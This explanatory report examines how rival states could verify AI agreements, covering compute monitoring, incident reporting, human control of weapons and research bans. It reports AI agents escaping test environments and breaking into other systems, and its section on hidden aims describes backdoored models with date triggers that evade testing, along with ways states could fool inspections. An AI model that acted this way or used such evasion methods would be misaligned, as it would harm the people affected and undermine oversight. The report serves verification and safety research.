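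The rounding errors could then serve as evidence of undeclared requests. If a state secretly added its own request to a group of declared ones, the chip might add numbers in a different order and change the last digits of the declared answers. Some group sizes give identical results, though, so the check wouldn't always work. Newer software, such as that used for DeepSeek-V4, removes the effect, so states would have to choose between that software and this check.

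Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The company is still building it and has published no results. Cankaya and colleagues argue that even a single server would fairly test the electronics, since a larger site would mostly need more of the same equipment. But a test on one rack cannot show whether inspectors could find every unmonitored cable or hidden transmitter in a building with 100,000 chips.

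### Internal research and forbidden uses

A network tap can monitor requests from a developer's own staff as well as its customers. If researchers send their requests from outside the data centre, the tap fingerprints those requests like any others, and a replay can show that the researchers used an approved model. Amodo lists this among the claims that verification might support.

AI agents make this harder because they can write code, run experiments and read the results inside the data centre, so little of that work crosses its boundary. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes the option of placing taps on links inside the data centre, which would record traffic there but also bring the verifier's equipment closer to the weights and algorithms. The state could also move internal use to a small undeclared site, since a research team needs far fewer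 chips than a public service with millions of users.

Rivals could more easily verify a rule that bans unapproved models from a declared site than one that lets customers use a certain model but bars AI researchers from using it. The replay would show the same model whoever used it, so to check the second rule, someone would have to read the requests and decide, for example, whether a piece of code was for a hospital database or for training the next model.

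Bans on particular uses raise the same problem. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to detect. Because the model is approved, replaying the computation succeeds. A program in the trusted cluster therefore has to judge the contents, and a fraudulent email may look like ordinary business correspondence.

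Random sampling is also unlikely to catch rare uses. If forbidden requests made up 1% of a data centre's traffic, as they might during a mass influence campaign, 3,200 random checks would almost certainly include some. If only one request in a million sought help with a biological weapon, the same number of checks would have a 0.3% chance of including one.

To guard against rare forbidden uses, states could require the approved system to include a filter that screens every request. Replays would then show whether the filter had been running, even if they included no forbidden requests. The two sides would still need to test how well the filter worked. A state determined to misuse its own model could also disguise its requests, and it would know the filter well enough to practise evading it.

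### What would the rival learn?

As with training logs, the number and timing of the hashes reveal how busy a data centre is. A rival could use this to estimate how many customers a service has and how fast it is growing. Replays could also reveal the model's approximate size, because the trusted cluster needs enough memory to hold the weights.

If each hash covered too little text, the verifier could also guess that text, as with the list of weapons sites. To guess a single token in a predictable message, it would have to try only about 200,000 possibilities. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could guess up to about seven tokens of ordinary text in a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about 100 packets together.

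The main privacy objection is that a computer supplied by a rival government would process some users' conversations during the replay, and those users would probably have no say in it. People tell AI models about their illnesses, legal troubles and unpublished work, and ministries may use the same services.

Supporters can answer that no person reads the text and that only the agreed result leaves. The sample is also tiny. Cankaya cites OpenRouter, a service that handles about two trillion tokens a day, at an average of about 6,000 per request. At that scale, 3,200 checks a day would open about one request in 100,000.

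This answer depends on how well the states seal the trusted cluster. Protecting text, such as a minister's questions, requires a tighter seal than protecting weights. At 1,000 bits a second, a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to leak, but a page of text would take less than half a minute.

If the cluster released 3,200 separate verdicts a day, a rigged computer could use them to leak about 400 characters of text. A single combined verdict would prevent this, and the state's own computer would detect it if the rival's computer reported a false failure.

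States could remove names and account details before the replay, as long as these were never part of the model's input. They could also exempt hospitals, law firms or government offices from the checks, but a state that wanted to run a forbidden model would then label the model's traffic as coming from one of these exempt users.

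## Could states verify that serious incidents are reported?

Even an approved model can do damage that its developer never intended, and may do it in another country. A government whose ports or power stations suddenly fail needs to know quickly whether it is under attack. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese experts warn that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

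### What the two governments have agreed

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the proposal later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington.

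The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council used the same phrase with "AI" in place of "SI", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments also announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with another exchange in November.

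The fact sheet doesn't define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). That leaves some cases open. If a criminal in a third country modifies a Chinese open-weight model and uses it to attack an American bank, China could reasonably say that the model is no longer its own.

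A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on AI safety but gives no terms. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent's account of the meeting covers military AI but not the incident channel.

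The two governments also disagree about whether such arrangements should lead to global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same division between the two presidents. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called for globally applicable rules in October, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A channel between two governments avoids this dispute because it needs no international body, but it also leaves no neutral party to examine a report that one side doubts.

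### Why silence is hard to interpret

A government that receives a report can compare it with other evidence. If no report arrives, the government can't tell whether nothing has happened or the other side is hiding something. The sampling methods described earlier don't help, because they need a list of records to sample from, and nobody has a list of the incidents that should have led to a report.

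A long period without reports can still be suspicious. If a state averaged three reportable incidents a year, occurring independently, it would have none in only about 5% of years. But nobody yet knows what rate is normal, and a state could report a few trivial incidents while hiding the worst.

The rival will discover some incidents for itself. If it has an independent 20% chance of discovering each hidden incident, a state that hides ten has an 89% chance of being caught at least once, but a state that hides only one has an 80% chance of going undetected. In practice the chance of detection would be lower, because the state would choose to hide the incidents that are hardest to see from abroad.

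A government may also fail to report an incident because it doesn't know about it. The usual model for the new channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987 and which still sends arms control notifications around the clock. Al-Sayed (2026) points out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that those governments were reporting on their own weapons, whereas private companies develop frontier AI. The United States regulates AI lightly, and some recent break-ins by AI models became known only because the companies reported them. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials are concerned about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

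A rival learns of an incident only if the company notices it, the company tells its government, and that government tells the rival. If each step works 80% of the time, the rival hears about only 51% of incidents, even though no leader has decided to hide anything.

### Triggers, logs and questions

Without an agreed definition of "serious", states could argue after every incident about whether it had to be reported. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend that the two countries first agree on definitions, then on procedures for notification and for reviewing incidents afterwards. The definitions would work best if they referred to events that leave evidence. For example, a state might have to report whenever a model enters a computer system in the other country without permission, or whenever a developer's staff need more than an hour to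 stop an agent.

States could build on domestic reporting laws. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include theft of model weights and loss of control of a model when either causes death or injury. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. Both deadlines are too long for a government that has minutes to decide whether it is under attack.

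Sealed logs could help the two sides investigate an incident. Each developer would keep a continuous record of what its agents did, which safety alarms went off and when staff intervened. Every hour it would hash the new entries together with the previous hash and send the rival only the result, which would total about 280 kilobytes a year. Changing or removing an old entry would alter every later hash. After an incident, the developer's state would open only the relevant hours, inside a trusted cluster.

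A state could still leave damaging entries out of the log from the start. To catch this, the verifier could compare the log with an independent record, such as the fingerprints from a network tap. A missing hour of records would also be a warning sign. After an explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several Russian stations that monitor the air for signs of nuclear tests stopped sending data, which drew more attention to the accident.

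States would need to keep their logs for years, since incidents can take months to emerge. They would also need a rule limiting when a rival may ask to open a log, because otherwise the rival could invent suspicions to read the logs.

A rival state has the best reason to ask about an incident when it causes harm outside the developer's country. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia could check that statement against the service's records, without access to the model.

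A duty to answer questions within, say, six hours would make silence easier to judge. The state would have to confirm the incident, deny it or say that it was still investigating. A defector or a recovered log could later disprove a false denial. But the duty works only if the state answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

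### An invented incident

Suppose an American company leaves an unreleased model running overnight as an agent to test the security of a simulated port. At 02:10 the agent gets onto the internet and breaks into a real port in China, where the cranes stop at 02:40. Chinese engineers trace the traffic to rented servers in Singapore, which a criminal gang or the American armed forces could be using. The company's staff stop the agent at 04:00 and tell their government, which alerts Beijing at 06:00.

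| American statement | What China could check | What China still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent broke into the port between 02:10 and 04:00 | Whether the port's records match the agent's log | Whether the agent entered other systems |
| The log is genuine | Whether it matches the hashes sent that night | Whether the company recorded everything |
| The agent has stopped | Whether the attack on the port has ended | Whether another copy is running elsewhere |
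| Nobody ordered the attack | The agent's written instructions | Whether an official gave a spoken order, or someone wrote the instructions as a cover story |

The hashes are useful here because the company sent the one covering 02:00 to 03:00 before its staff knew about the break-in, so the staff would have had no time to invent an innocent explanation. But a government planning a deliberate attack could have prepared an explanation in advance, so the log can't settle whether the incident was deliberate, which is the question that matters most to Beijing.

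The United States would also have doubts, since China might exaggerate the damage or falsely claim that the agent had stolen secrets. Public ship-tracking signals would show whether vessels had queued outside the port, and American investigators could ask for any code the agent had left behind. They would find it harder to disprove a claim about stolen files.

Now suppose the agent looks around the port's network, copies nothing and leaves. The cranes keep working and the Chinese engineers notice nothing. If the American government also keeps quiet, China can find out only if one of the people who know tells someone.

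### Witnesses, defectors and spies

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union, which had joined the Biological Weapons Convention banning biological weapons, blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth within a year but couldn't prove it. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. An American team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson then interviewed survivors and victims' families, and found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

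Insiders revealed the wider programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a large network of biological weapons laboratories under civilian cover. After Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected in August 1995, Iraq handed over a huge collection of documents and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. But another Iraqi, code-named Curveball, falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories, and the American government used his story to help justify the 2003 invasion. An informant can tell a verifier where to look, but a state accused on one person's word will demand other evidence.

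Inspectors can also ask for interviews. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview scientists privately and to take them and their families abroad for the interviews, but no interviews abroad took place before the war. Scientists had good reason to fear being seen to cooperate, since Kamel had returned to Iraq in 1996 and Saddam's supporters had killed him within days.

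Choosing interviewees at random would give them some cover, because the employer could not tell from the list who was under suspicion. Suppose 300 people work on a model and five know about a hidden incident. If inspectors privately interview 30 of the 300, they have a 41% chance of meeting at least one of the five. But that person would still have to disclose the incident, and both companies and governments can coach their staff. If an agent runs unattended overnight, there may be few witnesses to interview.

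Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report to their own government, but reporting to a rival government may be a crime. American law punishes passing trade secrets to a foreign government with up to 15 years in prison, and in China espionage can carry the death penalty. The physicist Joseph Rotblat proposed that disarmament treaties require states to give every citizen the legal right and duty to report violations to an international authority. For AI, the two governments could make it legal to report certain incidents to a joint commission and forbid employers from punishing anyone who did. However, a state could still punish a whistleblower on another charge, and asylum would not protect relatives who stayed behind.

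China would benefit more from whistleblowers than the United States would. American researchers have resigned and publicly accused their employers of recklessness, while Chinese researchers who did so would take a greater risk. American officials would therefore learn less from newspapers than Chinese officials would, and would have to rely more on spies and intercepted messages. A government may lose these sources if it reveals how it knows about an incident.

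### Two older promises to report

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 shows how rivals can handle incident reporting well. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years and had collided several times. The two governments promised to keep their ships at a safe distance, not to simulate attacks on each other's vessels, to give advance notice of dangerous exercises and to exchange information about incidents. Under the agreement, which provided for no inspectors, naval officers met every year to go through the complaints, often with photographs and ships' records.

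Serious incidents became less frequent, though in 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The meetings survived some of the worst years of the Cold War, partly because officers dealt with complaints quietly. Neither navy could hide an incident from the other, because both had been there. An AI agent visibly breaking into a foreign port would be similarly hard to hide, but a rival state might not learn of an agent that escapes inside its developer's own data centre.

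The United States and China signed a looser maritime agreement in 1998, which Godek and Elmgren recommend as a model for AI talks. It has been more fragile. China missed a scheduled meeting in 2020 and suspended the maritime talks in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The talks resumed in 2024.

The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents followed the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Under the convention, a state must promptly report any accident whose radiation may affect safety in another state, including its time, place and nature. It should also answer affected states' questions as far as it reasonably can. The International Atomic Energy Agency passes on the reports, but the convention gives it no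 power to search for unreported accidents.

In practice, countries rely on their own radiation detectors to find nuclear accidents that other states don't report, but detecting a release does not guarantee that any state will admit to it. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe measured a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, and most suspected the Mayak nuclear plant. Russia denied that Mayak was the source, and no state reported an accident. The levels in Europe were too low to be dangerous, so the convention may not have required a report.

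Most AI incidents would leave less evidence abroad than a nuclear accident that releases a radioactive cloud. An AI agent's network traffic can pass through several countries and look like ordinary cybercrime.

### What a report would give away

A useful warning includes how the agent got into the victim's system. The same weakness may exist in thousands of other systems, including the sender's own, and the recipient could exploit it before anyone fixes it. Admitting that an agent escaped also shows the rival that the developer's safeguards are weak, which could help someone steal the weights. If the model is unreleased, the report reveals that it exists and some of what it can do.

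Short, standard messages would reduce these losses. The first alert might give only the time, the systems affected, whether the activity has stopped and whom to contact, and it could leave out the developer's name. Technical details could follow once the victim had secured its systems, and a neutral body could coordinate the repair of any shared software. A state that asks about an incident also reveals which intrusions it can detect.

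### Would states report what embarrasses them?

A government is more likely to report an incident when it expects its rival to find out anyway. Suppose being caught hiding an incident would do five times as much financial and reputational harm to a government as admitting it. Hiding it would then be the better choice whenever the chance of discovery was below 20%. Halving only the harm from admitting it would lower that threshold to 10%.

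Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential system run by NASA have usually avoided a penalty for it. Rival states could likewise agree not to sanction each other for incidents they promptly report. This would be easiest for near misses. It would be harder if an AI agent had shut down a hospital, because the victims would want compensation and the public would want someone to blame.

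Lenient treatment might also protect developers who are at fault. Al-Sayed warns that exchanges between governments can obscure failures for which the developer is responsible. A treaty could give a reporting state some protection from its rival while leaving that state free to fine the company. The company would then have a reason to hide the incident from its own government, unless prompt reporting also reduced its penalty.

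States have the strongest reason to report an incident when staying silent could start a war. If a government's AI agent enters a rival's military network by accident, the government has an urgent reason to say so, even if that is embarrassing. The rival may not believe the explanation, but will probably find it more credible if the government has admitted smaller failures before.

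## Which commitments can no known method verify?

The checks described so far work best when breaking a promise takes a lot of equipment or causes damage the other country can see. Some promises that matter greatly to rivals are much easier to break unseen, because a state could do so by changing a few lines of software, letting a small team work on an idea, or copying a file.

### Human control of weapons

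On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne reports that he also described the agreement more narrowly, as a promise that no major military operation would start without human involvement. The broader wording would seem to stop a drone from choosing its own target, while the narrower wording might allow it if a general had ordered the operation.

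The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, but neither that article nor Xinhua's longer Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), mentions weapons. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

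Even a precise promise would be hard to check. A drone that waits for permission to fire can look exactly like one that doesn't, and the owner can change the software as soon as the inspectors leave. Reading all the software would expose military secrets, and inspectors might not understand it anyway.

Matthew Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification: Mechanisms to Ensure AI Arms Control Compliance*, a CSET report, proposes inspecting only the parts of a weapon that matter. For an armed drone, this would work as follows:

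1. The two states agree to open the weapon-release system to inspectors. Other parts, such as the operating system and fuel management, stay closed.
2. Inspectors assume that every closed part contains AI.
3. They trace where the release system gets its commands. If a command to fire can come from a closed part, they cannot confirm that a human is in control.
4. A short program that inspectors can read, called a checkpoint, controls what passes from the closed parts to the release system. It might let a navigation AI send target coordinates but block an order to fire.

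This could show that a human controlled the weapon on the day of the inspection. But Mittelsteadt warns that many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide up in this way, and that opening part of a weapon to inspectors may make it easier to hack. He also suggests other checks, but a determined state could get round them:

| Check | What it could show | How a state could get round it |
|---|---|---|
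| Look for AI chips | The release system has no special hardware for AI | Run a small AI program on an ordinary processor |
| Hash the software at each inspection | The software matches the approved version | Load the approved version before each inspection |
| Fit a device that sends out hashes between inspections | The software has not changed since the inspection | Give the device the approved version while the weapon runs another |
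| Monitor the radiation that the electronics emit | The weapon is running unfamiliar code | Refuse the monitor, since such emissions can also expose secrets |

Mittelsteadt quotes the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who said that verification should reveal a militarily significant violation in time to respond. A state needs years to build a large missile force, but it could send new software to thousands of drones on the first night of a war.

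A working human-approval checkpoint also does not show that anyone made a real decision. An officer who approves a computer's suggested target every ten seconds takes part in each attack but hardly exercises judgement.

For nuclear weapons, the nearest checkable substitute is a promise to store warheads away from their missiles. Software could not then launch a nuclear attack until people had fitted the warheads, and inspectors could open randomly chosen missiles to confirm that they carried no warheads. States that want to fire at short notice would refuse. The rule also would not cover conventional weapons or any AI that advises the people giving the orders. States could limit the number of large armed drones, but this would not control the software in the permitted ones, and small drones are easy to hide.

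### Bans on research into better algorithms

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would restrict research as well as training, because better algorithms would let developers build more capable models within the training limits. It would ban research that advances towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would also ban research that makes the treaty harder to verify, which could include better ways to train a model across many small sites. Countries would enforce these bans through their own laws, backed by what the draft calls "multifaceted verification".

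Verification is difficult because researchers can test many ideas with little computing power. The draft would not require approval for training runs below 10^22 operations, and would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations, so a team could run about 20 experiments of nearly that size a year without telling anyone.

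Important discoveries can take far less computation. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. They estimated that training their larger version took about 2.3 × 10^19 operations, which 16 H100s could now perform in about an hour.

A verifier would therefore have to watch people as well as chips. It could interview researchers, track where the leading ones work, and place auditors in former AI laboratories. It could also notice when scientists stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. But this clue would be less useful for AI, because leading companies already keep much of their research secret.

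Critics can object that this would give governments too much power over scientists. A state that tracks researchers to enforce a treaty could use the same records against its political opponents. The draft acknowledges "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but argues that the current race carries more.

A ban's boundaries would also be hard to define. Research into how models learn might make them safer, cheaper and more capable at once. The draft describes its restrictions as narrowly targeted, but officials would still have to decide which projects to stop, and rival states would have reasons to interpret the rules differently.

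American courts might not allow a broad ban on publishing. The United States restricted exports of encryption software in the 1990s, but a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code counts as speech under the Constitution. Supporters of the encryption program PGP legally exported its code by printing it in a book.

MIRI accepts serious drawbacks because it considers even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and it expects the chance to be higher if the AI race continues. Someone who thinks the risk is much smaller, or that developers can make advanced AI safe in time, will be less willing to accept surveillance of scientists.

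The closest substitute that states could verify is a limit on large training runs and large computing sites. This would slow research that is useful only at a large scale, since developers could not test it fully. It would not restrict theoretical work or small experiments, and a state could save up the results. Suppose one state secretly makes its algorithms three times as efficient each year while its rival stops all research. After three years, the first state would need only one twenty-seventh of the computing power to reach the same capability. It could then leave the agreement and use all of those improvements at once.

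### A promise that a model has no hidden aims

A model with a hidden aim behaves well most of the time but pursues another goal when it gets the chance. A developer might plant one, for example by training a model to put security holes into software it writes for foreign armies. Training might also produce one by accident, so a state could promise in good faith that its model had none and be wrong.

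Inspectors can't verify a commitment about a model's behavior by reading its weights. MIRI's draft notes that nobody can predict with certainty how a model will act in situations unlike its training.

Testing can only put an upper bound on how often a model misbehaves. If a model passes n independent tests, the verifier can be 95% confident that the model's failure rate is below about 3/n. After passing 10,000 tests, the model could still misbehave once in every 3,300 requests. A service that handles ten million requests a day might produce about 3,000 bad answers in that time.

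Even this limit holds only if the tests resemble real use. A model that misbehaves only when given a password, a certain date or news of a war will pass any test that doesn't include its trigger, and some models can recognise that they are being tested. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

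In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a developer can hide a trigger in a model so that no practical test of the model's answers would find it. They also showed that, for some simple types of model, even an inspector with all the weights could not find it.

More access does help investigators find hidden aims that are less well concealed. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, four teams looked for an aim that other researchers had trained into a model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. Rival states would normally be limited to questioning the model too, unless they could examine it inside a trusted cluster. Even then, failing to find a hidden aim would not prove that the model had none.

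States could instead limit the damage a model might do by agreeing to test each model for known faults, keep it away from power stations and nuclear command systems, and cap the compute used to train it. These rules would not cover harm done through permitted work, such as a model giving ministers subtly bad advice. A rival would also struggle to confirm what a model can reach inside a secret military network.

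### A promise not to use stolen weights

A state that has stolen its rival's model doesn't need a large data centre to run it. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would allow outside monitored sites together have 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, enough to hold a one-terabyte model. With cooling, they draw about as much power as ten electric kettles. These chips would be enough for a group of military hackers or a small research team, but not for a service with millions of users.

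If the thief offered the model to the public, its developer might recognise it. Before any theft, the developer could train the model to give a particular answer to a strange, secret question, then ask suspicious services that question. The thief could try to remove this mark by retraining the model, or avoid the test by using the model only internally.

Rivals could also agree to run only registered models at their large sites. If one state suspected that a rival had stolen its model, a trusted cluster could compare that model's weights with the registered ones. But this comparison would not reliably detect a model trained to imitate the stolen one, because the two could have completely different weights.

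The main gap in a limit on large sites is that the state could keep the stolen model elsewhere. It could also keep a copy on a portable drive until it left the agreement. A promise to delete the copies would have the same weakness. The developer's best protection is to prevent the theft, because preventing theft doesn't depend on the rival's honesty.

### Is an unverifiable promise worth making?

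Rivals have made such promises before. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not said this before, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the pledge did not reflect any fear that either country was about to hand over control. He called the principle "a good place to start", as quoted in The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

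Earlier promises also depended on software inside weapons. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their long-range nuclear missiles at each other, and the United States and China made a similar promise in 1998. No country could check another's targeting computers, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. The promises did little to prevent an attack, but they were easy to keep and signalled better relations.

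A promise can also affect people inside a government. An officer who objects to letting software launch missiles can point to the president's commitment, and an engineer who receives a forbidden order has a stronger reason to refuse or report it. If evidence of cheating emerges, the other state can hold its rival to its public promise.

The objection to unverifiable commitments is that only honest states give something up. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, while the Soviet Union expanded its secret programme after signing the convention banning such weapons.

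Whether a promise is worth this risk depends on how much an honest state would lose. Suppose each side gains B if both keep the promise, and an honest state loses L if its rival cheats. If the chance that the rival will keep its word is p, the promise is worth making when

p > L ÷ (B + L)

If the possible loss is a quarter of the possible gain, a 20% chance that the rival is honest is enough. If the loss is nine times the gain, the chance must be above 90%.

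By this measure, human control of nuclear launches is a good subject for a promise. Each state already has strong reasons not to let a computer start a nuclear war, so it would lose little by keeping its word. Human control of drones is harder to promise, because drones that wait for permission may lose to those that don't. A complete ban on AI research would be riskier still, since a state that secretly broke it might gain an advantage that lasted for years.

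An unverifiable promise can also do harm if leaders rely on it too much. They might cut spending on defence against autonomous weapons, or lose interest in developing better checks. The United States could risk being wrong about Soviet biological weapons because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A state that stopped its AI research because it trusted a rival's word might have no comparable protection.

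## What must be built and agreed before rivals could rely on these checks?

Most of the technical checks described so far are designs, small demonstrations or commercial products that nobody has hardened against a hostile state. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that barely 50 people worldwide are working on them, even by an optimistic count.

### Two judgements of readiness

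The two most detailed surveys of the field seem to disagree. Harack and colleagues, based mainly at Oxford, find that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology. Baker and colleagues, in their RAND paper, warn that until research advances, a state could probably evade every technical check.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two teams mean different agreements. Those that Harack and colleagues consider verifiable today are mostly agreements to share knowledge or chips, or to pool resources in a common project. They don't think states could yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but they expect this to be possible after five years of serious effort. Over the same period, their answer for detecting and responding to AI emergencies changes from "no" to "maybe", and for regulating AI weapons from "very limited" to "limited". So both teams think the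 tools for limiting a rival's AI work are not ready. Their judgements are not fully independent, since Miles Brundage co-wrote both papers.

Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty may have to cover. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. Harack and colleagues therefore sound more confident about a harder problem, but their forecast depends on states having the political will to install new equipment and build a jointly secured data centre. The forecast by Baker and colleagues depends on solving a list of research problems, such as how to show from the traffic between chips that a cluster ran only what its owner declared.

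They also disagree about how much an agreement could rely on people. Harack and colleagues doubt that inspectors and interviews could support an agreement by themselves, because people may be unreliable or leak secrets. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three of these rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think each of the six could eventually verify compliance alone, but say it is unclear how effective these three would be.

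The only methods states could set up quickly are those that rely on people, such as whistleblowing and interviews. These two are less independent than they look because they depend on the same employees. A government that frightened those employees into silence would weaken both.

### Time and money

Estimates of how long the tools would take depend mainly on whether they need new AI chips:

| What states would need | Estimated time | Source |
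|---|---|---|
| Devices outside the chip, such as network taps | Perhaps as little as several months | Harack and colleagues |
| A working system for checking rules on data centres | A few years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| A prototype for proving frontier training in zero knowledge | About 36 months | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
| Guarantee processors in most frontier AI chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |

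Outside devices could be ready sooner than new features inside AI chips because they don't need the most advanced factories, and the two sides could make them together or inspect them closely. The chip features might need the help of both Nvidia and Huawei. But a few months is the most optimistic estimate, and Harack and colleagues say that many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of installing network devices on a large scale.

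If chipmakers started on guarantee processors now, most frontier chips would have them between 2030 and 2034. The Institute for Progress cites statements by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI could fully automate their research by 2028. If those leaders are right, only outside devices and methods that rely on people might be ready in time.

Money is a smaller obstacle. The institute says that one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes tens of millions. At $30,000 each, the chips alone in a data centre with 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion, 100 times the cost of a $30 million test cluster.

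The institute wants the US government and industry to form a consortium that would fund research, build test clusters and eventually equip a whole data centre for verification. It also proposes a contest in which each team gets a small cluster and runs real AI work under mock agreements with the others. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one.

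Such a contest would produce evidence the field lacks. In most of the studies described earlier, the people who built a detector also designed the disguises it had to catch. The pilots by Amodo and Lucid are a start, but they cover only a few servers.

### The employees' letter

Much of the recent political interest comes from inside the AI companies. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter published on 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They warned that AI able to do AI research might improve faster than people could understand or control it, and said that no company or country wants to slow down alone. The letter had 1,324 signatures by early August (Willison, 2026).

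The letter's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed it. A week before it appeared, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The letter asks for the ability to slow down but doesn't say that anyone should slow down now. This helped it attract signatures, though most employees didn't sign. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a count that puts the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. The same post quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who thinks the letter plays down the danger that AI could destroy humanity, and mentions critics who fear that any preparation for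 a slowdown could lead to international tyranny.

The Institute for Progress objects that "pacing" could mean almost anything. It suggests that governments and companies first agree which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous. A company that reached that point would move staff and computing power to safety work or to new uses of existing models. The institute warns that without better verification, pacing could turn into a complete pause. Inspectors can already confirm that a data centre is switched off, but they cannot confirm that it is doing only permitted research.

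### Proof before trust

Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in China makes a related case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), arguing against the usual advice to rebuild trust before cooperating. The Cold War powers used seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections so that neither had to rely on the other's good intentions.

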